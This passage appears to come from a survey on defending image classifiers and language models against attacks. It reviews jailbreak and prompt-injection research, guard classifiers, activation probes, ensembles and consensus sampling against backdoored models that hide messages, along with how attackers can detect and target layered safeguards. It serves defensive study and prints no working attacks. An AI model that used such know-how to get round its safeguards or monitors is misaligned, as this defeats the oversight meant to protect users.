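Returning only the predicted class helps more. Sitawarin's group used HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, with 1,000 queries to search for the smallest per-pixel change that would fool each model. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.028 for the undefended model, 0.047 for PubDef and 0.154 for adversarial training, on a 0-to-1 scale. PubDef's average was above the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. On ImageNet, the averages for all three models were between 0.18 and 0.20, with the undefended model at the top of the range. These figures don't show which model is more robust, because 1,000 queries were probably too few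 to get close to the smallest change that would fool any of them.

An average can also be high because a few images need very large changes, even when many need only small ones. The same measurements could produce the full curve that *Adversarial Frontiers* recommends, by counting, for each budget, the images on which a smaller change fooled the model.

### Source models trained on the target's answers

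An attacker can also use queries to collect labels for training a new source model, as Papernot's group did with 800 queries. Noise does little to prevent this. With noise at σ = 0.02, PubDef still labels 88.9% of clean images correctly, so most of the labels the attacker collects would be right. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test this attack on PubDef.

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, ran this attack against nine other defenses. The attacker has some of the original training images and sees only the target's predicted class. The attack runs Papernot's cycle of labeling, training and generating new images four times, doubling the number of images between rounds. When it starts from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it collects labels for 400,000 images, far more than the other attacks in this section need to craft a single adversarial example. But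 the attacker collects these labels only once and can then craft any number of examples offline.

Three of the nine defenses combine several models: ADP, the error-correcting codes from the previous section, and BUZz. BUZz applies a different secret transformation to the image for each of up to eight classifiers, and rejects the input unless they all output the same label. The table gives the percentage of momentum examples that failed to fool each CIFAR-10 system. For BUZz, which used eight classifiers here, this includes rejected examples.

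| What the attacker has | Undefended | ADP | Error-correcting codes | BUZz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training images, no queries | 38.4 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 89.2 |
| 1% of the images, with queries | 79.3 | 73.1 | 93.3 | 99.3 |
| 25% of the images, with queries | 59.7 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 97.1 |
| 75% of the images, with queries | 39.2 | 17.6 | 22.9 | 94.2 |
| All training images, with queries | 25.9 | 14.7 | 22.9 | 92.6 |

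ADP gave no useful protection in any row, and an attacker with queries fooled it more often than they fooled a single undefended network. ADP was slightly more accurate than that network on clean images, and Mahmood and colleagues have no explanation for why it did worse under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ADP did about as well as no defense.

Training data helped this attacker more than queries did. An attacker with all the training images and no queries did better against the undefended network than one with queries but only a quarter of the images. Keeping the training data private is therefore worth some effort, even for a system that answers queries from anyone.

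The error-correcting codes helped only against the attacker with 1% of the images. BUZz helped against every attacker in the table, but it lowered clean accuracy from 92.8% to about 75.7%, so roughly a quarter of ordinary images got a wrong answer or none. Rejection blocks examples that fool only some of the classifiers, and it deprives the attacker of labels.

The 92.6% warrants caution because three of the four researchers also helped design BUZz, and their attack made little use of BUZz's weak points. The attack discarded every image that BUZz rejected, although an attacker can infer from a rejection that the classifiers disagree about that image. The researchers leave open whether also training the source model on the rejected images would strengthen the attack.

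## Training language-model safeguards on collected attacks

Ensemble adversarial training has a counterpart for language models, in which a defender collects attacks from other models, users and hired testers, and trains on them with the correct responses. These attacks can include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, such as helping to make weapons. They can also include indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for a user. The defender can train the language model itself or a guard classifier, a separate model that reads the prompt, the answer or both and blocks what it rates as harmful.

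Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can brighten a pixel in an image. The attacker also isn't limited to a small budget ε and may rewrite the whole prompt, so training has no well-defined neighborhood to search for the worst case.

Attacks on language models use tactics such as role-play, ciphers, or conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. An "unseen" attack may therefore be a known tactic applied to a new request, a variant of a known tactic, or a new tactic, and a defense can do well on the first and badly on the last. The main measure is the attack success rate, which depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Researchers use different judges, so their rates are comparable only within one paper. Refusing harmless requests, called false refusal, is the counterpart of losing clean accuracy.

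### Fine-tuning on a fixed set

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest procedure on a deliberately narrow task, preventing a model from giving usable bomb-making instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attacks on many harmful topics, taken from a public benchmark. They trained three models, with attacks making up 11%, 15% and 16% of the data and ordinary requests making up the rest.

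Before training, 4.4% of 321 known jailbreaks on the topic succeeded, and afterward none did. The models also resisted an automated attack that resembled the training data. But a jailbreak that the researchers wrote by hand, using an unfamiliar approach to the topic, succeeded in 10%, 50% and 60% of attempts on the three models, down from 100% before training. These figures seem to rest on only ten answers per model, so the differences between the models mean little. Increasing the share of attacks in the training data caused more false refusals.

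Google DeepMind used a much more elaborate version for Gemini 2.5, to defend against indirect prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the procedure:

1. Write varied conversations in which the model uses tools, such as an email reader, and handles simulated private data.
2. Run automated attacks to find injected instructions that make the model leak the data, and generate thousands more from the successful ones.
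3. For each successful attack, produce a response that ignores the injection and completes the user's task.
4. Fine-tune the model on the attacks and these responses, and train it further with reinforcement learning.

The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized on Gemini 2.0. These transferred attacks succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 92% on Gemini 2.0. The team then optimized new attacks directly on Gemini 2.5. The table gives success rates in percent for stealing a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

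| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic (natural language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Training lowered the average attack success rate from 89% to 42%. It almost stopped the attacks made of random-looking tokens but barely weakened the best natural-language attack on the unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability offset some of the benefit, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They write that the first test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness. They found no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

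### Generating variants of observed attacks

A defender can also wait for a new tactic to appear and then block it quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how few examples this takes. Their most effective method works as follows:

1. Find a successful jailbreak, for example by reviewing answers that the model has already given.
2. Have another language model write similar attacks that request other kinds of harmful content.
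3. Fine-tune a guard classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.
4. Adjust its threshold so that the system's refusal rate stays where it was.

The researchers used one observed example of each of six jailbreak tactics, plus 1,000 generated variants per tactic. Averaged over three language models, fine-tuning on this data reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same tactics, and by 93.6% on altered versions of those tactics, such as a different cipher. Fine-tuning on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of about 12% over both kinds of test attack, compared with about 1.3% when all the variants were included. Text filters that a language model wrote from the same data also worked well on the original tactics, but they lost more of their effectiveness on the altered ones than fine-tuning did.

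Every test attack belonged to one of the six observed families, so the 93.6% is little evidence of how well the defense handles tactics the defender has never seen. A new tactic would have to succeed at least once before the defender could respond, so Peng and colleagues recommend the approach mainly where a single failure does little damage. False refusals rose only slightly on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts, but the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, so the increase might be larger on other prompts.

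### Writing attacks from a policy

Anthropic's researchers found that fine-tuning a model on successful attacks from testers did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore trained guard classifiers on synthetic data. The data came from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describes harmful and harmless content:

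1. Write the rules, including harmless topics close to the forbidden ones, which limits false refusals.
2. Have a model with no training to refuse requests write prompts and answers for every category.
3. Translate and paraphrase this material, combine it with known jailbreak techniques, and have a model invent further attacks.
4. Add a large pool of harmless text, then train one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers.

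The second classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

For the main automated test, the researchers built 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques left out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers chose the blocking thresholds using their own jailbreak collection, so new attacks may succeed slightly more often.

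Paid outside testers also attacked an earlier prototype. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. The later, practical system had faced only automated tests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this gap. Further testing had found attacks that exploited the use of separate classifiers, one reading only the prompt and the other only the answer. The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half as many per attempt, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new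 design used the existing prompt classifier without special retraining, so showing it more of the conversation had helped even without new training attacks.

The final production system has further components and flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This result is much stronger evidence than the prototype's because the production system is usable, but it doesn't rule out that a determined expert could break the system. Experts outside the paid program used substantial effort and automated tools to find jailbreaks that worked across the target questions on an intermediate version.

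Researchers disagree about how much variety the training attacks need. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally became more robust as they added more ways of transforming the training text. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that selects and rescales some of a language model's attention heads, the components that relate each token to the others. The defense rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, and 96.6% when two families of jailbreak were added. The over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases. The underlying model may already recognize disguised requests as harmful, so that the defense only has to make it act on that recognition, whereas a separate classifier may have to learn the disguises.

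### Regenerating attacks during training

All these training sets stay fixed while the defended model changes. For image models, training on PGD attacks recomputed at every step eventually gave better robustness than training on a fixed set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published language-model defenses and broke most of them with success rates above 90%. They argue that language models also need training on attacks optimized inside the training loop.

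Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared the two approaches directly. In their method, one model plays both attacker and defender:

1. As attacker, the model disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
2. As defender, it answers the result without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
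3. A judge model rewards the attacker for harmful answers and for refusals of harmless requests, and rewards the defender for avoiding both.
4. Training updates the model in both roles, so the next attacks come from, and target, the updated model.

In theory, if neither role could improve further, the defender would respond safely to every prompt by the judge's standards, because it could always refuse. Real training doesn't reach that point. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that already had safety training. Both trained versions also had ordinary conversation in their training.

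| Further training | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Success of HarmBench attacks | Success of DAN attacks | False refusals of suspicious-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 0.8 |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| Regenerated attacks | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 3.1 |

Regenerating the attacks helped on two of the three attack collections and made no real difference on the third. It also more than doubled false refusals, though they remained rare. Self-play alone took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but the two took about the same time when the conversation practice was included.

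Training against a changing defender also makes the attacker's tactics more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. An attack that planned over several turns and adapted to the model's answers still succeeded 66% of the time against the self-play version of Qwen2.5-14B, down from 76% before training. That test did not include the model trained on fixed attacks, so it doesn't show whether regenerating attacks during training protects better against an adaptive attacker than using a fixed set.

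OpenAI has used regenerated attacks at a much larger scale, mainly to defend against prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) first compared three attackers in a small experiment: a language model with fixed weights, a similar one that could test its attacks on the defender, and one that trained alongside the defender. The third produced the most robust defender. They then trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, against many defenders at once, because attackers with one opponent tended to settle on a narrow set of tactics.

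The researchers included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training data. To make the test harder than the training, they trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red crafted new attacks with access to GPT-5.6's responses, fewer than 4% succeeded in one set of scenarios. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, and a different attacker might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, so the results are weaker evidence of resistance to them.

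Some defenses work even against an attacker trained to beat them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) covers methods that train a model to treat a request the same way with and without a jailbreak around it. ACT matches the model's internal activations in the two cases, and BCT matches its answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent for fixed attack templates and for an attacker trained from scratch against each version of the model.

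| Model | Attack | Undefended | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fixed templates | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trained attacker | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed templates | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fixed templates | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained attacker | 100 | 14 | 36 |

The trained attacker beat every undefended model almost every time, so the low rates for ACT are impressive. But against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the trained attacker succeeded less often than the fixed templates, 36% compared with 51%. As in the image tests, this suggests that the stronger attack missed some weaknesses, and it may have missed some in ACT too.

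## Combining different models and safeguards around a language model

A guard classifier trained on collected attacks still misses some attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4, Meta's public guard model, detects between 49% and 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the type. A builder can cover such gaps by adding safeguards, but only if the new ones catch what the first one misses.

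| Choice | Shared failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Read the answer as well as the prompt | A disguised prompt gets past every safeguard that reads only prompts |
| Read the model's internal activations | The same wording misleads every safeguard that reads text |
| Build guards on different base models | Guards inherit the same blind spots from pretraining |
| Use private training data or a private base model | An attack crafted on a public model also works on the guard |
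| Require several generators to agree | One model has a hidden fault, such as a planted backdoor |

### What each safeguard reads

A guard that checks only the prompt can refuse a request before the large model runs, but it may miss harm that becomes clear only in the answer. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, found that Llama Guard 2, given only the prompts, caught 71.6% of the jailbreaks that one automated attack produced for Llama-3-70B. A guard that checks only the answer can also miss attacks, because an attacker can get the model to write an answer that looks harmless without the prompt.

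Developers disagree about whether the guard that checks the answer should also see the prompt. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, hid the prompt from this guard because a prompt that fools the guard checking prompts might fool this one too. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a single classifier, described in the previous section, that sees both the prompt and the answer. That classifier was also larger than the answer classifier it replaced, which may explain part of its advantage.

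Even a disguise that works can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham's team applied two such disguises to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Activation probes with a separate classifier

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations the guarded model already computes, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

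Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe gives a score after every token. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag that opening. Cunningham's team averages the scores over 16 tokens and gives most of the weight in the training loss to the positions with the highest averages. The harmless opening then adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

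Their production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a loose threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

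The system refused 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the classifier. The classifier can therefore correct most of the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that scores below the probe's threshold, because that exchange never reaches it.

The next table compares this system with three earlier ones. An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

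| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

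The clearest gain is lower cost. The last system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but even if its true rate were the same as the third system's, testers would have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The table therefore doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more robust.

A test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers gives better evidence. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what the probe reads. However, nobody had designed these attacks to beat the combination.

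Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) paired a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a second copy of the model, prompted to act as a classifier. The system allows a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and sends it to the classifier otherwise. The table gives error rates in percent for the probe and the classifier on their own.

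| Error | Probe | Prompted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7 | 14.1 |

The probe and the classifier have different weaknesses even though both depend on the same model. When the system passed 8% of prompts to the classifier, it had a lower overall error than either part alone, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The researchers also found that a combined system could outperform the classifier alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They caution that the error bars are wide and that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

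### Several guards voting

A developer who runs several guards on every request must decide how many have to flag it before the system blocks it. Suppose three guards each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent.

| The system blocks if | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any guard objects | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.03% |
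| All three object | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If the guards always err on the same inputs, every rule for combining their verdicts misses 10% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests, just as one guard would, so the extra guards add computation without improving accuracy.

*AEGIS* (2024) describes an ensemble built to avoid this. Its guards use two base models, with 7 billion and 43 billion parameters, that differ in architecture and pretraining data. Some guards also treat borderline content as unsafe, while others allow it. Making a guard stricter in this way doesn't necessarily help it recognize a disguised attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that designers of guard ensembles have assumed from the members' apparent differences that they fail on different inputs, without measuring whether they do.

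The assumption can carry a whole guarantee. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), detectors at several layers of one language model vote on whether a text contains an injected instruction. If each of n detectors has a false alarm rate of at most β, and the system needs a share q of the votes to block, then the system's false alarm rate is at most

exp( −2n(q − β)² )

With β = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the limit is 4% for 10 detectors and 0.2% for 20. But the formula assumes that the detectors' errors are nearly independent. Each layer of a language model builds on the previous layer's output, so a text that misleads one detector may well mislead the others. If they all raised the same false alarms, the false alarm rate would stay at 10% no matter how many detectors voted.

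### Whether different models make different mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the premise on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used responses to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
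|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and again found correlated errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more, even when both company and architecture differed. On HELM, sharing a company added about two percentage points to the agreement rate, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy added more than five.

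Buying from two vendors may therefore add less diversity than a builder expects. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Similarity also helps attackers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks are more likely to transfer between models with similar internal representations.

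These agreement rates do not show how often two guards would be wrong on the same input, which is the rate that matters. Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both models missed. Two guards that are both wrong always agree, because a guard has only two possible verdicts.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Giving weaker models an equal vote may also have lowered the vote's accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but the result was based on only 12 shared wrong answers and was not statistically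 significant.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) offers some evidence for voting. It tests four models that judge whether content is safe, and records when a judge changed its verdict on a clear case after an edit that should have made no difference. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on less than 20% of the cases where either did. This overlap is small, but it doesn't prove that the judges err independently. If each judge changed its verdict on a fifth of the cases, independent errors would give an overlap of 11%. The edits were also not attacks, and an attacker would look for inputs that fool every judge.

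### Small draft models as a warning

Shared weaknesses can also help the defender. Cai and colleagues designed a safeguard that tries each prompt on a very small model first, on the theory that a jailbreak written for a large model will often work on the small one too:

1. A draft model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2 reads each answer together with the prompt. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a warning.
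3. If more than 15% of the drafts raise a warning, the system refuses. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model.

The drafts don't need to be good, because users don't see them. The small models almost never wrote anything unsafe in response to harmless prompts, but jailbreaks often produced at least some unsafe drafts.

The better version lowered the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG, an attack that adds random-looking tokens, but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which writes fluent text. GCG's prompts transferred to some small models up to 88% of the time, while most of AutoDAN's transfer rates were below 20%. The safeguard therefore helps much less against attacks that transfer poorly.

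The system also rejected attacks quickly, in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while a guard that waited for the large model's full answer took up to 334 seconds. It classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the prompt guard. That figure may be slightly too high, because a separate test of the settings found 95% at a threshold of 20%, where the system should block fewer harmless prompts than at 15%.

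Cai and colleagues discuss, but did not test, an attacker who optimizes a prompt to work on the large model but not on the draft model. They argue that such an attack would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens. This difference hinders attacks that use both models' gradients, but it does not stop an attacker who rewrites prompts in ordinary language and keeps the ones that get through.

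### Consensus among several generators

All these designs assume that someone, or some model, can recognize harmful content. That fails if a compromised model hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking image or a subtle security flaw in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose returning only outputs that several models could plausibly have produced. The builder has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

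1. Pick a model at random and let it generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k).
4. If it rejects y, try again, up to R rounds in total. If no round succeeds, give no answer.

For example, suppose there are three models and two are assumed safe. If they give an output probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.015/0.02, or 75%. If a compromised model gives its own output a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it 0.0001, the chance of acceptance is about 0.1%.

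Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of harmful outputs, even one that nobody has defined in advance, the algorithm's chance of producing one of those outputs is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. The guarantee also limits a compromised model's leakage to log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. With R = 4, the limit is 2.3 bits, compared with the 67 bits needed for the 20-digit number that the researchers hid in images.

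The guarantee does not cover how often the algorithm answers, which depends on the overlap between the safe models. This overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 22 times the safe models' average.

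The main practical obstacle is that two good language models can word the same long answer in many ways, so their overlap may shrink exponentially with length. The method is better suited to short, constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. The image experiment did not test this, because both safe sources were the same model. In that experiment, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number on 30 prompts, and by R = 4 it always gave an answer.

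Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but a single jailbreak may make most of the models unsafe at once, in which case the guarantee offers little protection. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a way to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a particular task, but the method still needs safe models that overlap.

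### Hiding the layers from the attacker

McKenzie and colleagues found that layered safeguards that had stopped ordinary attacks often failed against an attack designed to target those layers.

The first is not to reveal which layer refused. Refusals should look alike whether they come from a guard or from the language model, for instance by having the language model write all of them. Response times can also reveal the layer, so the researchers suggest running every request through all the layers even after one has flagged it. This conflicts with the probe systems described above, which save money by sending few requests to the expensive classifier. A builder could keep those savings and delay refusals to hide the difference in timing, but a system that stops an answer partway through still reveals that a layer flagged the text.

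The second approach is to use safeguards that differ from any model an attacker can get. McKenzie and colleagues recommend against publishing a guard model or a closely related one, or offering the guard as a separate moderation service. They also suggest training guards on private data or building them on an unpublished base model. The attacks on Google's Magika classifier showed that privately retraining a model with only a new random seed may not be enough.

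## Measuring whether layered safeguards fail together

The usual argument for layering safeguards assumes that they fail independently, so their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this product needs correcting when failures are not independent. An evaluator can measure the size of the correction.

Suppose two safeguards face the same attack prompts, and call it a breach when a prompt draws a harmful answer despite the safeguard. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two breach rates. The correlation ρ is 0 if the breaches are independent and 1 if they happen on exactly the same prompts. The share of prompts that breach both safeguards is

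joint breach = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2, the square root is 0.16.

| Correlation ρ | Joint breach | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | None |

The correlation between the two safeguards' failures, ρ, can be calculated from counts of breaches. If 20 of 200 attack prompts breach both safeguards, 20 breach only the first and 20 only the second, each safeguard's breach rate is 0.2 and the joint rate is 0.1. The correlation is then ρ = (0.1 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375.

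A low correlation can mislead when one safeguard is much stronger than the other, because ρ can reach 1 only if the breach rates are equal. If the breach rates are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ < p₂, the maximum ρ is √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ). For breach rates of 3% and 72%, the maximum is 0.11, and ρ reaches it when every prompt that beats the strong safeguard also beats the weak one. The weak safeguard then adds nothing, even though the correlation is close to zero.

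### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Some aircraft and railway systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions will not fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the theory and the evidence. The central model, which Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Even if two versions fail independently on any particular input, their joint failure rate over all inputs is

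P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in failure probability across inputs is never negative, so two safeguards fail together at least as often as the product of their failure rates, and more often whenever some inputs are harder than others. If half of all harmful requests never get past either safeguard, and each of the rest has a 40% chance of getting past each one independently, then each safeguard misses 20% of requests. Both miss 0.5 × 0.4² = 8%, which is twice the product of their miss rates (4%). The correlation between their failures is 0.25, although the safeguards share no flaw.

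John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Littlewood and colleagues add that some of these groups were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is of little use for predicting the reliability of a particular system.

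If the designers deliberately build two versions in different ways, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this idea to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. If Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' overall miss rates, then

P(both miss) = Q_A · Q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

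When the covariance between two layers' failure probabilities across attacks is negative, an attack is less likely to get past both than if the layers failed independently. The recommended way to achieve this is to choose each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others, and to measure every layer separately against each type of attack.

The models average over a fixed population of inputs, but attackers choose which attacks to send. The table shows invented figures for two safeguards, A and B, that fail independently within each type of attack.

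| Attack type | Share of the test | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking tokens | 45% | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Role-play | 45% | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Ciphers | 10% | 30% | 30% | 9.0% |
| Whole test | 100% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 2.0% |

Over the whole test, the pair misses 2.0% of attacks, whereas independence would predict 9.5%. An attacker who switches entirely to ciphers succeeds 9% of the time, more than four times the overall rate, although neither safeguard has changed. A measured correlation therefore describes the safeguards only under the attacks used to measure it. Littlewood and Strigini still defend using probability in security, because a defender remains uncertain about what attackers will do.

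### Same request, same prompt, whole system

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the target model finds improbable;
- a token-anomaly filter, which checks for unusual tokens without using a model;
- two probes, which read the target's activations at an early and a middle layer;
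- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which reads the prompt and the answer;
- a refusal prompt, a system prompt that encourages the target to refuse;
- a perturbation aggregator, which runs the target on four altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority.

The researchers set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. They used the attacks to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They tailored every attack to the safeguard it faced and ran each one three times with different random seeds. They then repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily.

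"Failing together" can mean three different things in such a study:

| Quantity | What the safeguards have in common | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | The harmful request, with a separate prompt optimized against each safeguard | Can attackers get the same requests past each safeguard? |
| Same prompt | The exact prompt | Does one prompt beat both safeguards? |
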